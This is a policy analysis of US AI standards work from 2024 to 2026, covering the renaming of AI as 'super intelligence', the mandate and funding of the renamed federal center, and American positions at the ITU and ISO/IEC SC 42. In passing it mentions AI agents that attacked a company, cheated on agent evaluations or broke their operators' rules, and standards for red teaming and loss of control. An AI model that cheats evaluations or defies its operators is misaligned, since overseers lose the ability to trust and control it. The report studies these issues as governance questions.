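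The administration was more hesitant to use the word "safety" again than to return to the subject. In the June order Trump promised to deploy "the best and most secure technology", but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had "the best and safest tech". The fact sheet came out seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the Hugging Face attack can't explain the change in wording. After the attack, the people who used the word were mostly journalists. They called the Accord a safety pact, and the Associated Press still described the renamed unit as the US center for AI safety. The administration spoke of "self-policing" and "risks".

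### From "AI" to "SI"

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". He signed an executive order to that effect, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September, the day of the Accord, and the White House published it that evening. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the order, links the new name to a public backlash over electricity prices and jobs, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

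The order requires executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. It exempts statutes and does not require agencies to change earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. NIST retitled its AI topic page the next day but kept the AI Risk Management Framework's old name, which the exception for historical documents would allow.

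Trump defined "super intelligence" by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. In federal usage the new term therefore covers the same technologies as the old one, including spam filters. Other people use it much more narrowly. *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, by Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the term for persistent, goal-directed agents that surpass human experts in several respects, and expressly contrasts them with chess engines and spam filters. The foundation gave its AI policy programme the new name in November.

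The federal meaning may change, because Trump told his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The definition had to reflect "the capabilities described in section 1", where Trump describes frontier systems that do more than imitate or automate human intelligence. Kratsios also had to assess whether it should replace the existing definition in law.

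If Congress kept the broad meaning, only the name would change. If it adopted a narrow one, the center's duty to work on "SI standards" would cover only advanced systems, and the center would have a clearer mandate on frontier models than it has ever had. Work on ordinary subjects, such as documenting the training data for a credit-scoring program, would then need to be assigned elsewhere or described by another term.

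The reasoning about exports stayed the same after the term changed to "super intelligence." The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says, "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards," repeating a sentence from the AI Action Plan almost word for word.

### The mandate of the renamed center

By 12 October news reports were calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit's published mandate lists the same six duties, in the same order, as the Commerce Department's June 2025 statement.

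| Duty | Change in wording | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" where Commerce had named the Information Technology Laboratory | Hardly any |
| Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks" | "SI" for "AI" | None; the examples are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
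| Assessments of American and adversary systems, foreign adoption and international competition | "SI" for "AI" | None |
| Assessments of flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | "SI" for "AI" | None |
| Coordination with defence, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence offices | None | None |
| Resistance to foreign regulation, and "U.S. dominance" of international standards | "SI" for "AI"; "NIST staff" for the Information Technology Laboratory | Hardly any |

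The Information Technology Laboratory does much of NIST's AI standards work, so its disappearance from the list could matter if another part of NIST took over that work. More likely, somebody at NIST shortened the text, perhaps before the renaming. The mandate also still refers to the "Department of Defense", although the June order says "Department of War", so whoever updated the page seems to have replaced only one term.

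The omissions are therefore more revealing than the edits. Since June 2025 the government had launched an initiative on agent standards, 700 agents had attacked an American company, and six developers had promised to have their systems audited for unintended behaviour. None of this appears in the center's duties. The center can study covert behaviour in American models, as it did with cheating on agent evaluations, but its mandate still does not require it to.

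In the name, "Standards and Innovation" became "Advancing Innovation and Standards". The duties stayed the same, so the new word order is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

### The State Department's instructions

American diplomats were told to use the new term before most of the government was. On 22 September, shortly after Trump's speech, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary of state, told staff of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs to change every reference to "artificial intelligence" "in our documents and positions" to "super intelligence". The bureau runs the US missions to all United Nations and other multilateral agencies, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that American representatives,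 including Kratsios, used the new term at the Security Council on 23 September.

The rest of the State Department followed in October. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged.

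These exceptions do not clearly cover new resolutions at the ITU, where the State Department represents the United States. A delegate can cite an existing resolution on artificial intelligence by its title, because it is a historical record. A new resolution still under negotiation is neither a historical record nor yet legal language, so Drager's instruction would seem to require "SI" in an American draft. Other governments would then have to decide whether to accept the term.

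At least one government, Russia's, had objected by mid-October. Deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov complained in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that Washington was trying to replace "generally accepted and clear terminology", and linked the change to an American wish for technological dominance. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Moscow has its own reasons to object to American leadership, but the point about terminology still holds. A standard needs one agreed name for each concept, and SC 42 has published a vocabulary for AI.

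The order has less force in SC 42 because it binds federal agencies but not ANSI or the companies in the advisory group. Microsoft's expert can still write "AI" in a draft. A NIST expert acting in a personal capacity probably can too, but an official NIST paper submitted to the committee would probably have to follow the order.

### The center's money

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same amount as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press reported that this was about one-eighth of the annual budget of CAISI's British counterpart. Over the same three years, the center began evaluating Chinese models, started work on agent standards and made agreements with more developers.

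H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill, would establish the center in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte believed the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the center required. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

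Kratsios told the July hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he did not commit the administration to a figure. He thought the center should recruit skilled people for temporary tours of duty, since they can earn far more in the private sector. His support was notable because five months earlier, in New Delhi, he had criticised a focus on "speculative risks".

A law would also make it harder to change the center by announcement. The commerce secretary changed its name and purpose in 2025 through a press release, and the White House could keep it out of a security memo because no statute gave it a role. A stable budget would also help the standards work, because an ISO project takes about three years and needs the same experts throughout.

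### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on the technology and report directly to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the administration's AI czar. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

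Eight days later CNA, a Singapore news outlet, carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns' removal. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with Commerce. Both accounts may be true, but "invited" makes Commerce's loss of control over the center sound more voluntary than the June instructions suggest.

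On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent director, although Commerce had said in July that it might name one within weeks. The head of NIST was filling in.

Supporters of the arrangement think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a fair argument, because in June the center was a small unit inside an agency inside a department, and an order that did not mention it moved some of its work to the NSA. Officials who work near the people drafting such orders can at least object before the President signs. Kratsios, one of the two proposed supervisors, had already spoken in favor of a larger budget.

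Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to suit the industry the center tests. Their worry about publication has more support, because Cairncross, the other proposed supervisor, was reportedly among those who told the center to stop publishing. He may not have been trying to protect any company, since secrecy about hacking skills has an obvious security purpose. But outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was withheld for security or because it embarrassed a developer, and the government has offered no way to check.

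The center's independence was already limited before these changes. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but Lutnick set its priorities and used its DeepSeek results to promote American products. Its authority abroad has come from documents that foreign specialists could read and test for themselves, such as the draft behind the evaluation guide from the network of institutes. White House supervision need not harm that authority as long as the center keeps publishing such documents with their full methods. Foreign partners would have much less reason to rely on the center's work if they received only its conclusions, about models that Washington also wants to sell.

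## 2024 to 2026 compared: what US delegations put forward in ISO, IEC and the ITU

The State Department controls the US delegation to the ITU, while companies dominate the advisory group for SC 42, so any effect of the new language should appear in ITU papers first. Those papers are also easier to compare because the ITU publishes each proposal under the name of the government that made it.

### AI proposals at the ITU

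The ITU's member states meet every four years at a plenipotentiary conference to settle its strategy, budget and leadership. For the 2022 conference in Bucharest, the United States and Canada submitted *Draft New Resolution* (2022), on AI technologies and telecommunications. The conference adopted Resolution 214 under nearly the same title.

Australia, Canada and the United States submitted their *Draft New Resolution* (2024) to the October 2024 assembly in New Delhi, which set the programme of the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T. The three governments wanted ITU-T's study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications, for example in running networks, securing networks that use AI and delivering multimedia services. This remit would cover software that predicts which mobile mast will fail next, but not a test of whether a chatbot helps somebody make a nerve agent. The sponsors also noted that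 other bodies, including the parent committee of SC 42, were already writing AI standards. The word "safe" appears in their draft only in the title of a United Nations resolution.

Some Asian governments wanted ITU-T to do more on AI. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), through which governments in the region prepare joint positions, had a proposal, *New Res (AI)*, for ITU-T work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications. It lists a lead contact from China and assisting contacts from India, Malaysia and Iran. The document appears on a site for a later conference, so it may not be the exact text that delegates debated in New Delhi, but the subject matches. According to *WTSA-24*, an account of the assembly by DNSRF, a non-profit that studies internet policy, negotiators held off attempts to give ITU-T work on AI safety and trustworthiness and to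 set up a new working group on AI.

The assembly adopted ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), which mentions "aspects of trustworthiness" in its preamble. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, concluded in *Defending the Internet at WTSA-24* that the resolution did not take ITU-T's standards work beyond its remit.

In October 2024, while the Biden administration still had an AI Safety Institute, the United States co-sponsored an ITU text that did not mention AI safety. A Chinese official or company expert was the lead contact for a text that did. DNSRF does not name the governments that resisted the safety wording, but it is fairly safe to infer from the narrower draft that the United States was one of them. That does not mean Washington opposed safety standards in general. American governments have long tried to keep the ITU out of subjects that other bodies handle.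 Global Partners Digital (2024) reported that China and India in particular were increasingly using ITU-T to promote their national standards on new technologies, which gave American diplomats another reason to keep ITU-T's AI work narrow.

The Trump administration took the same view of the ITU before the next plenipotentiary conference, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. In February Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, said the United States would fight any move to make the ITU an internet regulator, according to Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). She also supported the re-election of the ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. In March the US government proposed leaving the ITU's two founding treaties unchanged, arguing in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026)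 that members could change policy more efficiently by revising resolutions.

No revision on AI seems to have followed. Governments in the Americas prepare joint proposals through CITEL, the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission. A text becomes a joint proposal when at least six governments support it and no more than half as many oppose it. CITEL's *Status Update on PP-26 Preparations* (2026) lists two joint proposals and eight drafts as of 30 April, none of them on AI. One draft would abolish a resolution on innovation, and another calls for the ITU to set priorities and reform itself. CITEL could have added an AI text at its later meetings in September and October. The State Department's contact for the 2024 AI draft was coordinating one of CITEL's three preparatory teams, so a change of staff does not explain the difference from 2024.

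The American delegation also submitted proposals of its own. The firm deadline for contributions was 19 October, according to ITU's *Documents*. By 25 October ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) had 14 American addenda:

- nine would amend existing resolutions or decisions;
- three would leave resolutions unchanged;
- one is a new resolution on how the ITU processes satellite filings;
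- one has no title in the list.

None of the titles mentions AI or "super intelligence". The untitled addendum could concern either, as could a passage in the longest addendum, which amends Resolution 71, the ITU's strategic plan. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) points out that the conference could also accept late proposals.

The United States submitted a new resolution on AI in both 2022 and 2024, but in 2026 its only titled new resolution was about satellites. The most likely reason is that Resolutions 214 and 101 already limited the ITU's AI work to telecommunications, and reopening them would have given other governments a chance to widen them. If American diplomats followed the AI Action Plan's instructions in Doha, they probably did so by negotiating over other governments' texts, which leaves little public record.

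The conference ended with an agreement among 179 member states. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that the agreement included promoting the "secure and interoperable" use of AI, supporting international AI standards and helping developing countries build skills. NIST uses the same two adjectives for its agent initiative, but this is weak evidence of American influence because both words are common at the ITU, which exists to make networks work together. The published priorities use "safe" only to describe children's use of communications technology. The summary refers to "AI" throughout, not "super intelligence", the term American diplomats had been ordered to use.

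### Editors and companies in SC 42 before 2025

Americans held SC 42's chair and secretariat under both administrations. Both posts are meant to be neutral, so this continuity is weak evidence of which subjects the United States favours.

Editors have more influence over content, because they turn a working group's decisions into text. JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, published biographies of the speakers at a June workshop that it held while ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, was still a draft. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June* gives these project leaders and editors:

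| Project | Editor or leader | Employer or affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Marta Janczarski | Microsoft Ireland |
| Standards on AI risk management and impact assessment | Peter Deussen | Microsoft, Germany |
| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for bodies that certify AI management systems | Susanne Kuch | German Accreditation Body |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness of neural networks | Arnault Ioualalen | Numalis, France |
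| ISO/IEC 8183, data life cycle | Colin Crone | ISOCO, United Kingdom |
| ISO/IEC 5259-6, visualising data quality, and ISO/IEC 21221, beneficial AI systems | Stephen Kwan | San José State University (retired) and ANSI's board |

The one American editor among the speakers worked on data quality and beneficial uses of AI. His data project fits with the United States running SC 42's working group on data in 2024. The speakers were a small sample of the committee, so other Americans may have edited projects at the time.

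Microsoft is an American company, but the employees who edited the standards on management systems and risk were based in Ireland and Germany. Deussen also co-chaired the German committee on AI standards. Their biographies give no indication that the two took instructions from the US government. A large company can work on a subject through several national bodies at once, so if the White House persuaded the American advisory group to drop a topic, the company's staff in Dublin or Berlin could keep working on it.

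Microsoft's staff were also active in SC 27, the security committee. Janczarski chaired the Irish group that settles Ireland's position there, and Deussen took part in its work. SC 27's main AI project, ISO/IEC 27090, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It predates the Trump administration and is the project closest to "AI security" in the sense of protecting systems from attack. It is unknown whether American contributions to it rose after January 2025, but a rise would be good evidence that the new vocabulary had moved effort from one committee to the other.

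### Testing and red teaming after January 2025

The biographies are too early to show whether Americans took on different projects in SC 42 after January 2025, and the committee's public work programme does not list which country proposed each project. The best evidence for this period is a report on a plenary meeting in Sydney by MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The report was online by December 2025.

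The committee's testing standards form the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Two parts had just reached the publication stage. Part 2 covers techniques for testing an AI system throughout its life. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, using methods such as simulation and mathematical proof. Both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples. The ballots for a standard take about 38 weeks, not counting drafting, so both projects almost certainly began under Biden.

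Part 8, which was still in progress, bears more directly on frontier risk. It covers what makes a benchmark useful and the assessment of generative AI that responds to prompts, including red teaming and safety evaluation. NIST's 2024 standards plan listed red-teaming protocols among the sub-topics that might need more study before standardization. An international committee was therefore working on a subject that NIST had treated cautiously, and its contributors still called it "safety" after the US government had largely stopped using the word.

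But Part 8 is not evidence of American policy, because MLCommons describes itself as a technical contributor and does not claim to speak for any government. A standard on how to build a benchmark also leaves developers free to choose what they test. It could help a laboratory design a sound test of whether a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, but would not oblige anyone to run that test or act on the result.

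American officials could easily contribute to Part 8 because the center's draft on automated evaluations (AI 800-2) covers similar ground, and the network of government institutes has already based a guide on it. It is not known whether any American expert has taken AI 800-2 to SC 42.

MLCommons was also working on ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to implement the management system standard. MLCommons wants companies to run benchmarks throughout a system's life, not just once before release. If the committee accepts this, an auditor of a company's AI management could reasonably ask for repeated test results, including safety results where the company's risks call for them.

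### NIST's zero drafts

NIST cannot write a standard for SC 42, but it can offer a text for experts to start from. It announced a project to do this in March 2025. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, describes the process. NIST chooses a topic and publishes a concept note or outline. It collects comments in writing and at listening sessions, writes a draft and collects more comments. It then submits the text to a standards body through the usual procedures "at an advanced stage". NIST hopes to save time and to hear from people who would never join a committee.

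Dunietz listed the four topics that NIST originally offered:

- public documentation of datasets and models;
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation;
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content;
- concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and the people involved with them.

NIST went ahead with documentation and testing. It said it chose these topics based on comments from interested parties and adjusted the choice to limit overlap with existing standards projects. It left open the possibility of returning to the other topics.

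Synthetic content is a surprising item on the list, because NIST reportedly cut references to labelling it from the consortium agreement in the month it announced the project. That cut looks more like an edit to one document than a general ban by the administration, since NIST would hardly have offered a banned subject as a possible international standard.

None of the four zero-draft topics concerned biological weapons, hacking capability or loss of control. NIST chose subjects with a "science-backed body of work", and the AI Safety Institute had acknowledged that testing for misuse was immature. The 2024 plan, which Dunietz co-wrote, had already left out these risks.

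The testing draft will be general in any case. NIST plans a framework in which each organisation sets its own requirements and objectives, and the draft will not concentrate on particular test methods. NIST took a similar approach in a draft four-stage method for building evaluations that organisations can tailor to their own needs. It asked for comments on that draft until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Users of either document choose which hazards to test for, so a hospital could use it to test a diagnostic tool and a frontier developer could use it to test for help with cyberattacks.

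The documentation draft is further along. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reported on 31 July that the draft was open for comment until 16 September. The draft offers guidance and templates, including lists of fields that developers should or could fill in when they publish information about a model or dataset. A field for dangerous-capability test results would be enough to connect such a template with frontier risk.

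NIST took 16 months to go from the announcement to a first draft, which it still has to revise and submit. If an ISO/IEC committee took up the draft at the start of 2027, the project would ordinarily have until the start of 2030, although a nearly complete text should shorten the work. NIST may submit the draft to a body other than SC 42, because it has promised the text only to "a standards developing organization".

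### Six topics, 2024 and late 2026

The table separates what the government did at home from what Americans are known to have promoted in committees. "Documented" means a published paper or an official's statement establishes the point, "inferred" means the point follows from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means the available papers do not settle it.

| Topic | US position in 2024 | US position in late 2026 | Main sources | Strength of evidence |
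|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Tested at home; missing from the topics for international standards | Still tested at home, with a classified benchmark under the NSA | 2024 standards plan; June 2026 order; NIST (2026) | Home policy documented; no committee proposal inferred |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested at home; missing from the standards topics | Still tested at home by the center | 2024 standards plan; AI 800-1; NIST | Home policy documented; no committee proposal inferred |
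| Agent security | Not on the standards list | A leading topic, with the aim of American leadership in international bodies | 2024 standards plan; NIST | Aim documented; committee proposals unknown |
| Foreign models | No published priority | Tests of Chinese models for security flaws and party narratives | Commerce statement of June 2025; DeepSeek evaluation | Home policy documented; no committee proposal inferred |
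| Loss of control | Missing from the standards topics and from the misuse guidance, except in a definition | Voluntary practices for incidents with frontier agents | 2024 standards plan; October 2026 practices | Home policy documented; committee position unknown |
| Bias and social harms | Bias tests ready for standards work; bias among the concerns that standards should address | Orders to remove diversity and misinformation from the AI RMF | 2024 standards plan; Israni; AI Action Plan | Home policy documented; advisory group's position unknown |

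US domestic policy changed on four of the six topics, namely agents, foreign models, loss of control and bias. On the other two, cyber risks and biological and chemical risks, the government mainly changed who does the testing and how much it publishes. The evidence about the standards committees is much more limited, and none of it establishes that American experts dropped or introduced a frontier-risk proposal after January 2025.

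A slide NIST presented in March 2026 fits this division. NIST listed testing for cyber, chemical and biological risks as work with other federal agencies. It separately listed making the United States a "pre-eminent force" in AI standards and did not connect the two.

### How much SC 42 had to lose

Sceptics can object that this comparison was bound to find little change. SC 42 had published little on frontier AI by late 2024, and the Biden administration had not asked it for more, so there was not much to remove.

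The objection is correct about published standards, and it weakens the common assumption that the administration's rejection of "safety" must have removed frontier risks from international standards. But it does not account for proposals that Americans might otherwise have made, such as a text based on the unfinished misuse guidance, which the zero drafts do not replace. SC 42 works slowly, so if nobody submitted such a text in 2026, the gap in published standards would appear in about 2029.

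Other governments could have started an SC 42 project on dangerous capabilities, because one country cannot block a new project, even if it holds the chair. If SC 42 still has no such project by the end of the decade, American policy can be only part of the reason.

SC 42 has also taken up parts of the subject under other names, such as controllability and human oversight, and an American delegate who wanted to avoid the word "safety" could easily support that work. Under the new language, a proposal that named loss of control in its title would be harder for American officials to support, because they would have to explain their support to the White House.

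### Politics, companies and technology

The political reframing, the priorities of companies in the advisory group, and new technology could each explain a change in American positions. Changes caused by the reframing should date from January 2025, appear first in texts the government controls, and be missing in allied countries with different governments. Positions that reflect company priorities should stay fairly steady across a change of president, because much the same firms fill the advisory group. If technology is the cause, other countries should move in the same direction at about the same time.

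New technology best explains the rise of agent security. Singapore and Britain led joint tests of agents before NIST launched its initiative, so governments with quite different politics were taking up the same work. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies added to the pressure because they wanted guidance that would help them sell agents. Politics explains how the administration described the work, but an administration of either party would probably have had an agent programme by 2026.

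The US focus on foreign models is harder to attribute to the change of administration, because DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in the month Trump took office. R1 gave any government a reason to test Chinese systems, and Britain also said it would test models from any country. The choice of what to test for was more political, because the White House specifically asked for evaluations of Chinese censorship and party narratives. The US was never likely to propose such a test in SC 42, because China votes there.

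Events influenced American work on loss of control more than politics or companies did. NIST included misaligned behaviour in its January 2026 request on agents, and after the July attack on Hugging Face it joined the security agencies in issuing practices for agents that break their operators' rules. This change went against the direction of the administration's language, so it is good evidence for the effect of technology. It has reached domestic guidance, but no American proposal to an international committee is known to have followed.

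Politics is not needed to explain the committee evidence on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Americans are not known to have proposed standards on these risks under either president, and both administrations had reasons of secrecy not to. The US wish to limit the ITU's mandate also predates 2025. Politics may still explain the absence of an American AI text in 2026, because the White House had become more hostile to international governance, but companies had their own reasons to prefer SC 42.

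It is especially hard to tell whether politics or company interests explain American positions on regulation. In July 2024, while Biden was president, Israni, an Intel director who led the advisory group, warned that countries sometimes conceived AI rules too broadly and could hinder innovation. He also wanted the government to promote standards led by the private sector. Vance made a harsher version of the same argument in Paris seven months later. If American experts now favour general, voluntary test methods over standards that set conditions for release, they may be following the White House or taking a position they would have taken anyway.

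Bias is a better test because the two explanations predict different things about it. An official might extend the White House's order on diversity in the AI RMF to bias between groups. Companies have reasons to keep bias as a topic in international standards. Israni named it first among the social concerns that standards could help with, and he warned that separate national and regional standards would raise the cost of compliance. A company that sells recruitment software in Europe must address discrimination there whatever NIST publishes, and would rather follow one international method than several regional ones.

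If politics decides American positions in SC 42, the United States would probably start to oppose projects about bias or abstain on them, and American experts would probably withdraw, whereas if companies decide, US support would probably continue. If ANSI disclosed how the United States voted, a few votes on bias projects from before and after January 2025 would be enough to tell which is the case.
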